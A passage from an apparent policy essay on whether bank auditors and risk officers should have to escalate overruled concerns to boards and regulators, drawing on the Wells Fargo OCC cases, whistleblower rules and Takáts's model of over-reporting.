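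### What Wells Fargo's chief auditor knew

Between 2013 and 2016, thousands of employees in Wells Fargo's retail business opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. They also moved customers' money without consent and falsified personal details. They were under pressure to meet sales goals, and many feared losing their jobs if they fell short. The misconduct cost the bank more than $3 billion.

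David Julian became chief auditor in 2012 and reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) on the two auditors, he had learned from internal presentations by August 2013 that cases of sales misconduct were rising and that every region had them. He read two *Los Angeles Times* articles on the subject that autumn and winter, and after the first he raised it with the management committee that oversaw the bank's risks. From 2014 to 2016, that committee ranked sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks in every report but one.

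Julian's department nevertheless did not test how branches opened accounts in those three years. It planned one audit in 2015 that would have done so, but removed sales practices from it that October. Julian testified that he did not learn of the change until March 2016. In the meantime, his reports to the audit committee still said the audit would focus on account opening and sales practices. His auditors also concluded in October 2015 that the bank's management of sales risk needed improvement, but the department did not share this finding with anyone outside it.

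In May 2015 Julian told the board's risk committee that recent audits had found nothing systemic. None of those audits had tested account opening in the branches, so they could hardly have found a systemic problem there. The business head in the screening case reasons the same way about his unscreened payments. Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, testified that he could not recall Julian raising serious concerns about sales misconduct with the board before October 2016.

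The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, found that Julian had not planned adequate audits, had reassured the board instead of telling it about the problem, and had not mentioned three adverse findings when a committee reviewed executives' bonuses in 2016. His $7 million personal fine was based partly on the 2003 interagency statement, which is guidance and carries no penalty of its own. Under that statement, the duty to escalate ends with the board, and the Comptroller did not suggest that Julian should have gone to the OCC.

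Julian and his fellow auditor argued that only the IIA's professional standards applied to them. The Comptroller replied that those standards are a baseline for internal auditors everywhere, and that auditors at a large national bank must also follow the OCC's handbook and meet its heightened standards.

### The audit director

Paul McLinko ran the audits of the Community Bank and reported to Julian. In January 2013 a member of his team told him that the head of corporate investigations considered sales integrity "still his #1 concern". McLinko did not recall telling Julian. That November he received a notice that 177 bankers were suspected of simulated funding, which means moving money into new accounts to make them look used. The bank had already dismissed 30 people. McLinko admitted that he had not read the whole notice or shared it with Julian.

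McLinko also approved the decision to drop sales practices from the 2015 audit, and told Julian about it five months later. His failure to escalate therefore meant not telling Julian and, through Julian's reports, the board. McLinko's expert witness thought he could reasonably rely on Julian to decide what the board should hear. The Comptroller rejected the expert's evidence because, taken at face value, it would have left McLinko with little responsibility for anything.

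The Comptroller also found that McLinko had grown too close to the managers he audited. He wanted them to see his team as "more of a partner" than an auditor, and promised them that the reports to the board's committee would contain no surprises. The Community Bank's risk officer edited one of his team's draft audit reports, and some of her changes remained in the final version. He told her what he had discussed with the OCC and asked her to avoid a combination of topics when she spoke to examiners. The Comptroller treated this conduct as a loss of independence, and made no separate finding that McLinko had failed to report to the OCC.

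### The risk officer and the examiners

That risk officer was Claudia Russ Anderson. She worked in the business rather than in an independent control department, and reported to the head of the business, Carrie Tolstedt, with a second reporting line to Loughlin. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) in her case found that she had set up weak controls, had not challenged the sales goals or escalated the problem, and had misled examiners.

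The bank's policies required her to offer "credible challenge", which meant using her expertise to present an alternative view to the people running the business. The Comptroller thought she should have told Tolstedt and Loughlin that the sales goals were driving staff to cheat. She said she had challenged the goals orally, but the Comptroller gave this no weight because nothing in the record supported it. Control staff who object only in conversation may be unable to prove later that they objected.

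Her failure was again a failure to escalate internally. She met Loughlin alone every month, yet he testified that he did not recall "proactive monitoring", the check her team ran to find simulated funding. She argued that he already knew in general terms about the misconduct. The Comptroller answered that a superior who knows of a problem still needs to hear how it is developing and whether the controls work.

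In 2015 OCC examiners asked Russ Anderson how many people the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct, and she gave them figures that added up to 190. A year earlier, managers of the Community Bank had told an internal committee that the number was between 1,000 and 2,000 a year. She said the OCC already had this information. The Comptroller held that an examiner who asks a question is entitled to an accurate answer, even if the information is already in the OCC's files. She had also told examiners that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals. At the hearing she said instead that nobody lost their job *solely* for that reason.

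The finding about monitoring thresholds is more debatable. For some months, her team's check flagged only the most extreme 0.01% of employees, or about four people a month. A looser threshold later raised this to about 18. Examiners asked her how the bank detected misconduct but did not use the word "threshold", and she said she would gladly have told them if they had. The Comptroller held that a candid answer would have included the thresholds. This ruling brings the American duty to answer closer to Britain's duty to volunteer information, although an examiner must still raise the subject.

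One of her emails supports the concern that staff will keep bad news out of documents that regulators can read. In April 2014 a colleague wanted her to include what was not working in her slides for a risk committee. She preferred to say it aloud, because "this deck is subject to the regulators review". At the meeting she told the committee that the controls were adequate.

### From the judge to the Comptroller

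An administrative law judge, Christopher McNeil, heard the three cases together over 38 days and recommended penalties in December 2022. Such judges work within the agencies' own system, and the head of the agency makes the final decision. McNeil found that each of the three had failed to challenge managers and escalate known problems. His 78-page summary uses the phrase "failure to provide credible challenge" 14 times, according to McGriff's *Expanded Regulatory Exposure for Risk Officers & Internal Auditors* (2023), an insurance broker's briefing. According to passages quoted in the briefing, he also found that all three had misled regulators about the controls.

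The Comptroller's decisions were narrower. Only the decision on Russ Anderson includes a finding that the defendant misled examiners. The Comptroller also rejected the judge's finding that the three had profited from their misconduct, refused to ban Julian from banking, and left open whether the auditors had breached their fiduciary duties to the bank. He imposed the recommended fines in full, which required him to find that each person had recklessly engaged in an unsafe practice, meaning that they had disregarded a known or obvious risk of substantial harm. The fines also required either a pattern of misconduct or more than a minimal loss to the bank, and he found both.

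The auditors argued in their defence that the directors already knew about the misconduct or were hearing about it from others, and that more reports would have overwhelmed the board with repetition. The Comptroller replied that the board needed repetition because the misconduct had gone on for nearly four years. He reasoned that nobody could enforce the duty if it were enough that someone else knew. This is stricter than the British and Irish rules on reporting to regulators, which make some allowance for a colleague's report. The strictness seems reasonable inside a bank, where a repeated warning takes up only a few minutes of the directors' time.

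The Comptroller's decision in Julian's case could also affect a head of audit whose concern the board has overruled. Under the IIA's standard, her duty ends once the directors have heard her. But Wells Fargo's audit charter said that auditors ensure that risk issues are "escalated and resolved", and the Comptroller held Julian to that wording. At a bank with a similar charter, the head of audit in the screening case should probably raise the gap with the committee every quarter until someone closes it, rather than record the first refusal and drop the subject.

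### How $18.5 million became $150,000

| | David Julian, chief auditor | Paul McLinko, audit director | Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they failed to tell | The board | Julian and the board | The chief risk officer |
| Did the Comptroller find that they misled the OCC? | No | No | Yes |
| Penalty sought in January 2020 | $2 million | $500,000 | $5 million and a ban from banking |
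| Comptroller's order, January 2025 | $7 million | $1.5 million | $10 million and a ban from banking |
| Settlement, 2025 | $100,000 | $50,000 | No fine and no ban |

The OCC's lawyers raised their demands during the case. Julian called this retaliation for his refusal to settle. The Comptroller said new evidence had shown how widespread the misconduct was.

Julian and McLinko appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. McLinko argued that there were errors in the evidence and procedure and that the time limit for penalising him had expired, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executive Appeals $1.5 Million OCC Penalty* (2025). The OCC (2025) announced settlements with both men on 25 April. They did not admit the allegations or accept the judge's findings, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). Each accepted an order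 requiring him, in any future bank job, to follow the bank's policies and keep his audits independent or objective.

Russ Anderson appealed to a different court, the Eighth Circuit, and settled in October 2025 as the hearing approached. The new order replaced the January one, and she dropped her appeal, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). She was 67 and had retired, but if she works for a bank again, she must give its chief executive a copy of the order.

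The settlements ended the appeals, so no court ruled on whether an internal auditor can be personally fined for failing to tell the board something. It is unclear why the OCC retreated. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, McNeil, by then retired, speculated that the agency expected to lose in court. All three defendants had argued that they were entitled to a jury, but that argument has since done badly in other cases. Orrick's *Fifth Circuit upholds OCC enforcement action* (2025) describes the court's rejection of it on 8 September 2025, six weeks before the OCC settled with Russ Anderson. Another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the FDIC's similar in-house process in a ruling that ABA Banking Journal reported in September 2026. The OCC also got a new head in July 2025, and the defendants had many other arguments.

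The OCC maintains that its actions were warranted, and points to more than $43 million in penalties from former Wells Fargo executives. McNeil thought that branch employees who had lost their jobs would find the auditors' fines "laughable". The bank's insurance paid for the defendants' legal defence, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars and possibly more than $100 million. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian said he would have had to settle early if he had been paying the lawyers himself.

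Those who settled earlier paid more. Loughlin paid $1.25 million, about eight times what the two auditors and Russ Anderson paid between them. Of all the Wells Fargo executives, he came closest to having a concern overruled. He had repeatedly proposed sending people into branches posing as customers, and wrote that he had "never received much support". He also held quarterly meetings with Tolstedt and Russ Anderson to try to reduce the sales pressure. An officer in his position could reasonably conclude that raising a concern inside the bank offers limited protection.

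Tolstedt was the only executive to face a criminal charge. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. The harshest legal response was therefore to deceiving the regulator, while the auditors faced only civil penalties for staying silent with the board.

### Would telling the regulator have helped?

Julian believes that the OCC pursued him to distract from its own failures. He cites a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner said that management was the problem and that focusing on audit was like trying to "'pin the tail' on the wrong donkey". He also complains that McNeil excluded evidence of what the OCC had known and done. The Comptroller held that the agency's knowledge would not have excused the defendants' conduct.

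That is a fair answer about Julian's fault, but it doesn't settle how much a report from him to the OCC would have achieved. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had identified significant problems with the bank's sales practices and had not acted on them promptly. It sent the bank five formal findings about those practices in June 2015, yet the bank kept its sales goals until October 2016. An auditor's report in 2013 would have given examiners an earlier and more detailed account than they had, and the *Los Angeles Times* articles would have made it hard to dismiss, but it is impossible to know whether the examiners would have acted faster.

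### Macris and Haider

In February 2016, Britain's FCA fined Achilles Macris £792,900 for not volunteering information to it. Macris ran the London arm of the JPMorgan office whose "London Whale" trades lost about $6 billion in 2012. The FCA found that he had not told its supervisors how serious the portfolio's problems were, either at a meeting in March 2012 or in a telephone call that April. This breached an earlier principle whose wording on disclosure is almost unchanged in Conduct Rule 4.

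The fault in the Macris case was failing to tell the regulator, and telling everyone at the bank would have made no difference. But Macris ran the business that was losing money, so the bad news was his own. A head of audit who reports someone else's bad news has less reason to hide it and more reason to fear the person responsible.

The US case against Thomas Haider concerned a failure to act. He was chief compliance officer at MoneyGram, a money transfer company, until 2008. Fraudsters were persuading people to send them money through MoneyGram's outlets, with help from some of the outlets' operators. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider in December 2014 and sued to collect it. He argued that the duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme fell on the company alone. In January 2016 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss the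 case, holding that the government could seek the penalty from an individual.

Haider settled in May 2017, agreeing to pay $250,000 and accept a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. He took responsibility for not cutting off outlets despite strong signs that they were complicit. He also accepted that, under his programme, the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the fraud department's information.

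The case for personal liability is stronger against Haider than against the auditors, because he had the power to stop the harm. An internal auditor cannot close a branch or cancel a sales goal. She can only test and report, so it makes sense to judge her on whether she did those things, not on whether the harm continued.

### Should control staff be personally liable?

Compliance officers object that cases like Haider's make them responsible for decisions that others control. They work with the budget and authority that managers allow them, and regulators then judge them with hindsight. The New York City Bar Association and several financial trade groups made this argument in a 2021 proposal for limits on such cases, warning that the fear of ruin would drive capable people out of compliance. Officers who stay might also avoid getting involved in difficult decisions, because an officer who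 helps solve a problem may later look responsible for it.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, said in Regulatory Notice 22-10 (March 2022) that a chief compliance officer's role is generally advisory and that the title alone does not make her liable for poor supervision. FINRA will charge her under its supervision rule only if the firm has given her supervisory responsibilities, in writing or in practice, and she has failed to carry them out reasonably.

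Even then, FINRA weighs the circumstances. It counts against her if she knew of several warning signs and did nothing, or if the failure harmed customers. It counts in her favour if the firm gave her too few resources or too many other jobs, or left her duties unclear, or if she tried in good faith to do her job, for instance by escalating violations to the firm's leaders.

This answers much of the complaint about responsibility without power. An officer who warns her chief executive and is refused would probably be safe, while one who never mentions the problem probably would not. But the notice gives her no reason to go beyond the chief executive, since the internal warning already counts in her favour. The notice also covers only brokerage firms. The OCC made no comparable promise to bank auditors, and when it narrowed its definition of unsafe practice in 2026, it did not change the standard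 for individuals.

After McNeil's recommendations, McGriff advised companies to check that their insurance policies covered risk officers and internal auditors and, where possible, their fines. Good cover makes it less likely that one accusation will ruin an honest auditor, but it also means a fine may do little to deter a dishonest one.

### What happened to those who spoke

Many Wells Fargo employees reported sales misconduct, mostly through the bank's ethics hotline. Their complaints went to a team that Russ Anderson managed, inside the business they were complaining about. In 2014 the team handled nearly 11,000 allegations and referred 693 of them, about 6%, to the bank's investigators. If someone reported a colleague for opening an unauthorised account, the team closed the case as long as fewer than 15% of the colleague's new accounts lacked signatures and no customer had complained.

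James Richards, who headed the bank's work on financial crime, told the board's audit committee that the Community Bank was dismissing 14 people every business day. He said that Russ Anderson was "extremely irritated and disappointed" with him afterwards. The directors learned more about the scale of the misconduct from that figure than from the auditors' yearly assessments, which praised the Community Bank's culture and controls.

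Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, warned its board in 2004 that the sales culture was out of control and that the bank was growing too fast. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him that November. Moore brought a claim under Britain's whistleblowing law, and the bank settled it on terms that required him to keep quiet.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, knew about Moore's allegations. KPMG, which was also the bank's external auditor, investigated them and sided with the bank, and the FSA accepted KPMG's conclusion. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived only through a takeover and public money. Moore did not speak publicly until February 2009, when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, denied the allegations but resigned from that post within days.

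Moore warned mainly about how HBOS sold retail products, but the bank's largest losses came from corporate lending, so acting on his warnings might not have saved it. His case still shows a weakness in relying on protection from retaliation. The law let him claim compensation after he had lost his job, and the settlement then kept his account from the public for four years. A duty to report would not have helped much either, because the regulator had already heard his complaint. The regulator needed to investigate the complaint itself instead of accepting the view of a firm that the bank paid.

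### Waiting 120 days for a reward

The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected, so they would get at least $500,000 if the SEC collected $5 million. The SEC's 2011 rules generally exclude internal auditors and compliance staff, because finding violations is already their job. Without that exclusion, an auditor might report a violation straight to the SEC without giving her employer a chance to fix it.

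There are three exceptions to the exclusion:

- She reasonably believes that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial harm to the company or investors.
- She reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since she told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or her supervisor. If they already knew, the 120 days run from when she received the information.

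Suppose a head of audit tells her audit committee on 1 March that the company is booking false sales. She can go to the SEC at any time, but under the third exception she qualifies for a reward only from 29 June. The rule resembles a staged duty, except that it doesn't require her to go to the SEC. It also sets a fixed deadline, which Section 10A and Canada's law on actuaries do not. But she gains if the company does nothing, which gives her a reason to report the problem once, quietly, and wait until 29 June.

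In August 2014 the SEC made its first award to someone in such a job, paying more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties. The employee had reported wrongdoing internally and went to the SEC after the company took no action within 120 days. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an overruled concern that reached a regulator and led to a penalty. In April 2015 the SEC paid between $1.4 million and $1.6 million to a compliance officer under the first exception, which requires no wait. That exception would matter most for a defect that does harm every day. In the screening case, a wait of 120 days would let through another 720,000 payments. However, the head of audit in that case probably could not claim an award, because the SEC pays only for information about breaches of securities law.

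## Do duties to report bring the right problems to regulators?

No study has measured whether a duty to report overruled concerns tells regulators about serious defects that they would otherwise miss. Evidence on related duties suggests that regulators could receive too many reports or too few. American banks and other financial firms, which report on their customers, filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, and very few of these start an investigation. External auditors, who under Section 10A report on the companies that pay them, send the SEC fewer than ten reports a year. A head of audit who reports on her own bank is in much the same position as these auditors, so too few reports are probably a greater danger than too many.

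### Surveys and experiments

*The incentives matrix* compares duties to report with the alternatives most directly. In its experiments, Feldman and Lobel surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees and compared how rewards, protection from retaliation, duties to report and liability affected willingness to report illegal conduct. Offering money sometimes led to less reporting.

An employee who would have reported because it was right may hesitate if a payment makes her look as if she is profiting from a colleague's trouble. Psychologists call this crowding out. A legal duty at least avoids this problem, since nobody suspects her of obeying the law for money. Feldman and Lobel also found differences between men and women, and a "holier-than-thou effect", people's tendency to think themselves more principled than others. Lawmakers presumably share this tendency, and may choose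 rewards because they underestimate how often other people act on principle.

These results are weak evidence of what a head of audit would do. She might lose her job for reporting, a risk that survey respondents did not face when they said they would report. Most employees on a representative panel are not control staff, who already have a professional duty to raise problems inside the firm. The surveys also concerned illegal conduct, and a control defect that managers have refused to fix may be legal.

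A later field experiment tested rewards with real reports. Employees of Afghanistan's education ministry could confidentially report colleagues who had not turned up for work. Among those shown examples of the penalties absentees might face, 15% reported someone without payment and 10% with it. Among those promised that the government would not see their reports, payment raised the share from 6% to 12%. Payment therefore reduced reporting only where a report could hurt somebody, as a report to a bank supervisor always can. But the experiment did not test a duty to report, so it cannot show whether a duty would have worked better.

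### Who brings frauds to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who had exposed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In an earlier draft, they credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16%, auditors and the media with 14% each, and the SEC with 6%. In the version published in 2010, the shares for employees and auditors were 17% and 10%.

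In the draft, journalists exposed as many frauds as auditors did, although they had no duty to look for them. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditing, people and bodies with an explicit mandate to find fraud exposed only 35% of cases, compared with slightly more than half afterwards. This is some evidence that stronger duties work, but much else changed at the same time. Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, and every other auditor had seen what could happen to a firm that missed a fraud.

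Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards help. When a company defrauds the US government, an informant can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These rewards affected who detected fraud without increasing the number of frivolous suits. This finding seems to conflict with the survey results, but the size of the rewards may explain the difference, since a small payment can insult someone who wanted to do the right thing, but several million dollars can make up for a lost career.

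The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many frauds auditors noticed and kept quiet about, or how many frauds managers corrected after a private warning. Those corrections would count as successes for a staged duty, so the auditors' share may understate what they achieve. The study also concerns fraud, which usually involves hiding something, whereas in the screening case nobody is hiding the gap from the board. A journalist or a junior employee would also be less likely to recognise the gap as a story.

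### How a heavier penalty can make reports less useful

Regulators worry about receiving too many reports as well as too few. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for money laundering reports. A bank handles a payment that may be money laundering. It can spend money examining the payment, which gives imperfect evidence of whether it is laundering, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. A bank that reports an innocent payment pays only the cost of filing.

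If the fine is very low, the bank does not examine the payment. With a moderate fine, it examines the payment and reports it only if it looks suspicious. With a very high fine, the bank reports everything, because even an innocent-looking payment might turn out to be laundering. The government then learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing, so the chance of a successful prosecution falls to what it was with no fine, and the bank has wasted money on monitoring and paperwork.

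The bank starts reporting innocent-looking payments when the fine exceeds c/(q × I), where c is the cost of filing a report, q is the chance that such a payment is actually laundering, and I is the chance that the government would prove it without a report. If filing costs $100, q is one in 1,000 and I is one in 10, the bank starts reporting these payments once the fine exceeds $1 million.

Takáts's model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more harmful crimes more intensively, so a smaller fine is enough to make the bank report everything. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States increased both investigation and fines, which Takáts considers an intuitive response but a mistake.

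The bank in this model reports on a customer. A head of audit reports on her own employer, so retaliation also matters to her. In a simplified version of her decision, she reports when

p > (c + R) / F

where p is the probability that her concern proves serious, c is what reporting costs her in time and legal advice, R is the expected cost of retaliation, and F is the expected penalty for wrongly staying silent.

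Suppose that heads of audit at a country's banks raise 1,000 concerns a year, and the supervisor can examine only 50 reports. Forty of the concerns are strong, each with a 60% chance of proving serious, 160 are moderate, with a 20% chance, and 800 are weak, with a 2% chance. On average, 72 will prove serious. Reporting a concern costs $5,000, and expected retaliation adds $45,000. The reports all look alike, so the supervisor picks 50 at random.

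| Expected penalty for silence | She reports if p is above | Reports received | Serious defects among them | Serious defects the supervisor finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| $500,000 | 10% | 200 | 56 | 14 |
| $5 million | 1% | 1,000 | 72 | About 4 |

The highest penalty brings all 72 serious defects to the supervisor, which then finds about four of them.

Protection from retaliation can have the same effect as a heavier penalty. If a new law cut R to $5,000 while F stayed at $100,000, the threshold would fall from 50% to 10%. The supervisor would again receive 200 reports and find 14 serious defects. Economists have seen a similar effect in the laboratory, where players made more reports, both true and false, when they could easily obtain protection. The false reports gave the players acting as prosecutors less reason to investigate.

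The flood of weak reports does harm only because the supervisor cannot tell them from strong ones. Takáts assumes that a bank cannot convey everything it knows about a payment in a short report. A head of audit can probably convey more, since she can attach her test results and say how confident she is. If the supervisor could rank the reports accurately, it would examine all 40 strong ones and 10 moderate ones, and find about 26 serious defects however many weak reports arrived. But auditors who fear a $5 million penalty might describe every concern as strong.

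Limiting the duty to overruled concerns would also help, by giving managers a reason to fix problems before the supervisor hears of them. It would not make each report more informative. Suppose that managers fix nine in ten concerns for this reason, whether serious or not. Even at the highest penalty, the supervisor would then receive only 100 reports, about seven of them serious. If it examined half of the reports, it would still find about four serious concerns, but it would miss only about four others instead of 68, because managers would have fixed the rest. The nine in ten is an invented figure, and managers might fix the cheap defects and refuse to fix the expensive ones, which may well be more dangerous.

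### What the suspicious activity reports show

Takáts tested the model against American data. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering nevertheless peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern fits the model, but it also has other possible explanations. Suspicious activity reports began only in 1996, so their number would have grown for some years anyway, and after 2001 investigators may have shifted their attention from ordinary laundering to terrorism.

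According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up about 12% from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) attributes about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024 to the ten biggest filers.

Nobody knows what share of these reports investigators use, and the available measures give very different impressions. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that agencies track their own results but that no complete government-wide data exist. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that some agencies have trouble deciding what it means to "use" a report. It covered the routine reports that firms must file on cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything looks wrong. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, asked participants in its survey *Getting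 to Effectiveness* how often law enforcement had contacted them about a report.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigations by the tax authority (IRS) that began with a report, 2025 (FinCEN) | 11.7%, about nine in ten of them from a suspicious activity report | Covers one agency |
| New IRS criminal investigations whose main subject already had a report on file, 2025 (FinCEN) | 88.6% | Does not show that the report helped |
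| Suspicious activity reports that led to an inquiry from law enforcement, 2017 (Bank Policy Institute) | Median of 4%, at banks that kept records | Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank |
| Routine cash reports that law enforcement opened through FinCEN's portal, 2014–2023 (GAO) | 5.4% | These reports need no suspicion, and opening one is not the same as using it |

FinCEN also surveys the people who search its database, and about nine in ten of those who replied said the data helped them find new leads. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. GAO found that only 2% to 10% of those surveyed responded to FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022.

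Critics prefer to count the investigations that reports start. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that reports of every type led to about 275 IRS investigations in 2025. On the post's own assumptions, however, that figure covers only investigations that began with suspicious activity reports, and the total for all types is about 308. The 275 amount to about one investigation for every 17,500 suspicious activity reports filed. The comparison is a little unfair, because the IRS opens only about 2,600 criminal investigations a year in total and other agencies also use the reports. The FBI arrested 5,957 people in 2025 whose cases had some link to these reports or to the routine cash reports. Still, the comparison shows how small a share of so many reports any one agency can follow up.

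The low percentages are less of a problem than they seem, because investigators mostly use the reports as a database. They searched these and the routine reports nearly 64 million times in 2025. A detective who types in a suspect's name may find a report that nobody has opened for six years, without sifting through the millions of others. Over-reporting therefore does less harm in such a system than Takáts's model implies.

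A bank supervisor could not use reports of overruled concerns in the same way. The supervisor needs to read about the screening gap while payments are still going through it, and finding the report in a search six years later would be of little use. Crying wolf is therefore a more serious risk for reports about defects than for reports about customers, if enough people report defects.

### Does fear of penalties lower quality?

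Evidence from Europe is mixed. In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, Unger and van Waarden (2009) studied a change from fixed to risk-based reporting rules, which governments had hoped would reduce over-reporting. In most countries the number of reports rose and their quality fell, because firms feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) reports that Dutch supervisors relied on educating firms, while American supervisors preferred harsh sanctions.

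Gara and colleagues tested the effect of enforcement in Italy by comparing banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks then filed more reports, especially if the inspectors had taken action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. If banks had been reporting without good reason, only the low-quality reports would have increased, but the high-quality ones increased too.

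This is good evidence that enforcement need not make reports uninformative. It is still consistent with Takáts's model, in which a moderate fine improves reporting and only an excessive one damages it, because Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections. The study also treated reprimands and fines alike, so it cannot show at what point a penalty becomes too heavy.

The American incentives favor filing. A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters says nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too much, and expects that nobody will. AI systems that can take a case from the first alert to a finished report are starting to come into use and could greatly increase the number of reports. These systems lower c in the model, and Takáts had already warned that a lower c could lead to crying wolf.

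Takáts suggests lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period without fines for banks that have reported well. A fee makes sense for a bank that can file thousands of reports at little cost, but it would be perverse to charge a head of audit, who already risks her career each time she reports. A version of the fine-free period would suit her better. If the law excused her whenever she had investigated a concern properly and recorded why she thought it minor, she would have less reason to report weak concerns to protect herself. Britain's guidance on Rule 4 comes close to this, since the FCA considers whether a manager who stayed silent had made reasonable enquiries.

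Retaliation is the main reason to expect few reports from control staff. The law forbids banks to tell customers about suspicious activity reports, so customers normally never learn of them and R is close to zero. But the payments head would probably know within a day who had reported his refusal. The small number of Section 10A reports is consistent with retaliation deterring reports, although American auditors also have to reach several conclusions before they must report. In the worked example, if R were $200,000 and the penalty $100,000, nobody would report even a concern that was certain to prove serious. Regulators who set a light penalty to avoid a flood of reports might therefore receive none.

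### Would people stop talking to control staff?

Opponents of a duty to report also argue that it would make people less candid. If the payments head knows that the supervisor may hear about any problem he refuses to fix, he might stop telling the auditors which of his systems are out of date. His engineers might discuss the gap by phone instead of by email. The auditors would then have fewer findings to escalate, and the bank's own directors could know less than they do now.

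American lawyers made this argument successfully in 2002 and 2003. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress told the SEC to set standards for lawyers who advise listed companies. In November 2002 the SEC proposed that a lawyer with evidence of a material violation should report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive and, if necessary, to the board or one of its committees. This part of the proposal resembled the internal auditors' standard.

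The next step became known as "noisy withdrawal". It would have applied if the company did not respond appropriately and the violation was ongoing or imminent and likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. An outside lawyer would have had to resign and tell the SEC within one business day that she had done so for professional reasons. She would also have had to disown any document she had helped file with the SEC that she believed was false or misleading. A lawyer employed by the company could have kept her job but would have had to disown the documents. Neither would have had to explain what was wrong, but the SEC would have known which company to examine and which documents, if any, the lawyer had disowned.

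The American Bar Association and many law firms objected to the rule. They argued that executives tell lawyers about doubtful plans because lawyers keep secrets, which gives the lawyers a chance to talk the executives out of breaking the law. An executive who feared a noisy resignation might not ask for advice. Opponents also said the rule would conflict with lawyers' confidentiality duties under state law and set lawyers against their own clients.

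In January 2003 the SEC adopted the internal steps and postponed the rest. It also proposed an alternative in which the lawyer would resign and the company would have to report the resignation within two business days, but it has adopted neither version. Its rules allow, but do not require, a lawyer to tell it about a material violation to prevent substantial injury. Because noisy withdrawal never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have made clients more secretive.

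The argument is weaker for internal auditors than for lawyers. A client chooses to consult a lawyer and can withhold information from her, but an auditor has a right to see the bank's systems and records. The auditor in the screening case found the gap by testing payments, without needing the business head to tell him about it. He also has little confidentiality to lose, because bank examiners can already read audit reports and working papers.

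However, that access has already made some people careful about what they write. At Wells Fargo, Claudia Russ Anderson preferred to say some things aloud because regulators would read her slides. A duty to report might lead managers to do this more often. Some control staff would instead put more in writing, because they would want a record of their objections, which Russ Anderson lacked.

A staged duty also gives managers a reason to be candid. If the payments head tells the auditors about a fault and fixes it in time, they don't have to tell the supervisor. If he hides it and the auditors find it later, he has less time to fix it and has to explain why he said nothing. But if he doesn't expect to fix the fault, the duty gives him a reason to keep quiet.

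Leniency could reduce that temptation. In a theoretical model, Angelucci and Han find it best to give an employer a partial amnesty when one of its employees reports its misconduct. Employers who tolerate something harmful then have a reason to encourage their staff to report it. In the screening case, a bank might face a smaller penalty for the gap if its head of audit reported it. The directors would then have less reason to resent her report, although the payments head might resent it just as much. The amnesty would have to be partial, because a full one would let a bank leave any defect open until somebody reported it.

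The argument about candour is harder to answer when compliance officers give advice before a decision. A product manager who is unsure whether a new service is legal can ask the compliance team or quietly go ahead, and much of the team's value depends on managers asking. If each rejected piece of advice could reach the regulator, some managers would stop asking. A duty to report known defects in existing controls, but not advice on plans, would avoid most of this problem.

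Auditors may also become less candid. A head of audit who does not want to report her employer can avoid the duty by grading a serious finding as moderate. The supervisor would then receive no report, and the board would see a milder finding than it does today. A heavy penalty for failing to report might make this more tempting, unless it also covered grades she could not reasonably defend.

### What nobody has measured

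No published study appears to test a duty to report that begins when managers refuse to fix a problem. Canada's duty on insurers' actuaries is the closest existing rule, but there seems to be no study of how often actuaries report under it or whether it leads insurers to act sooner.

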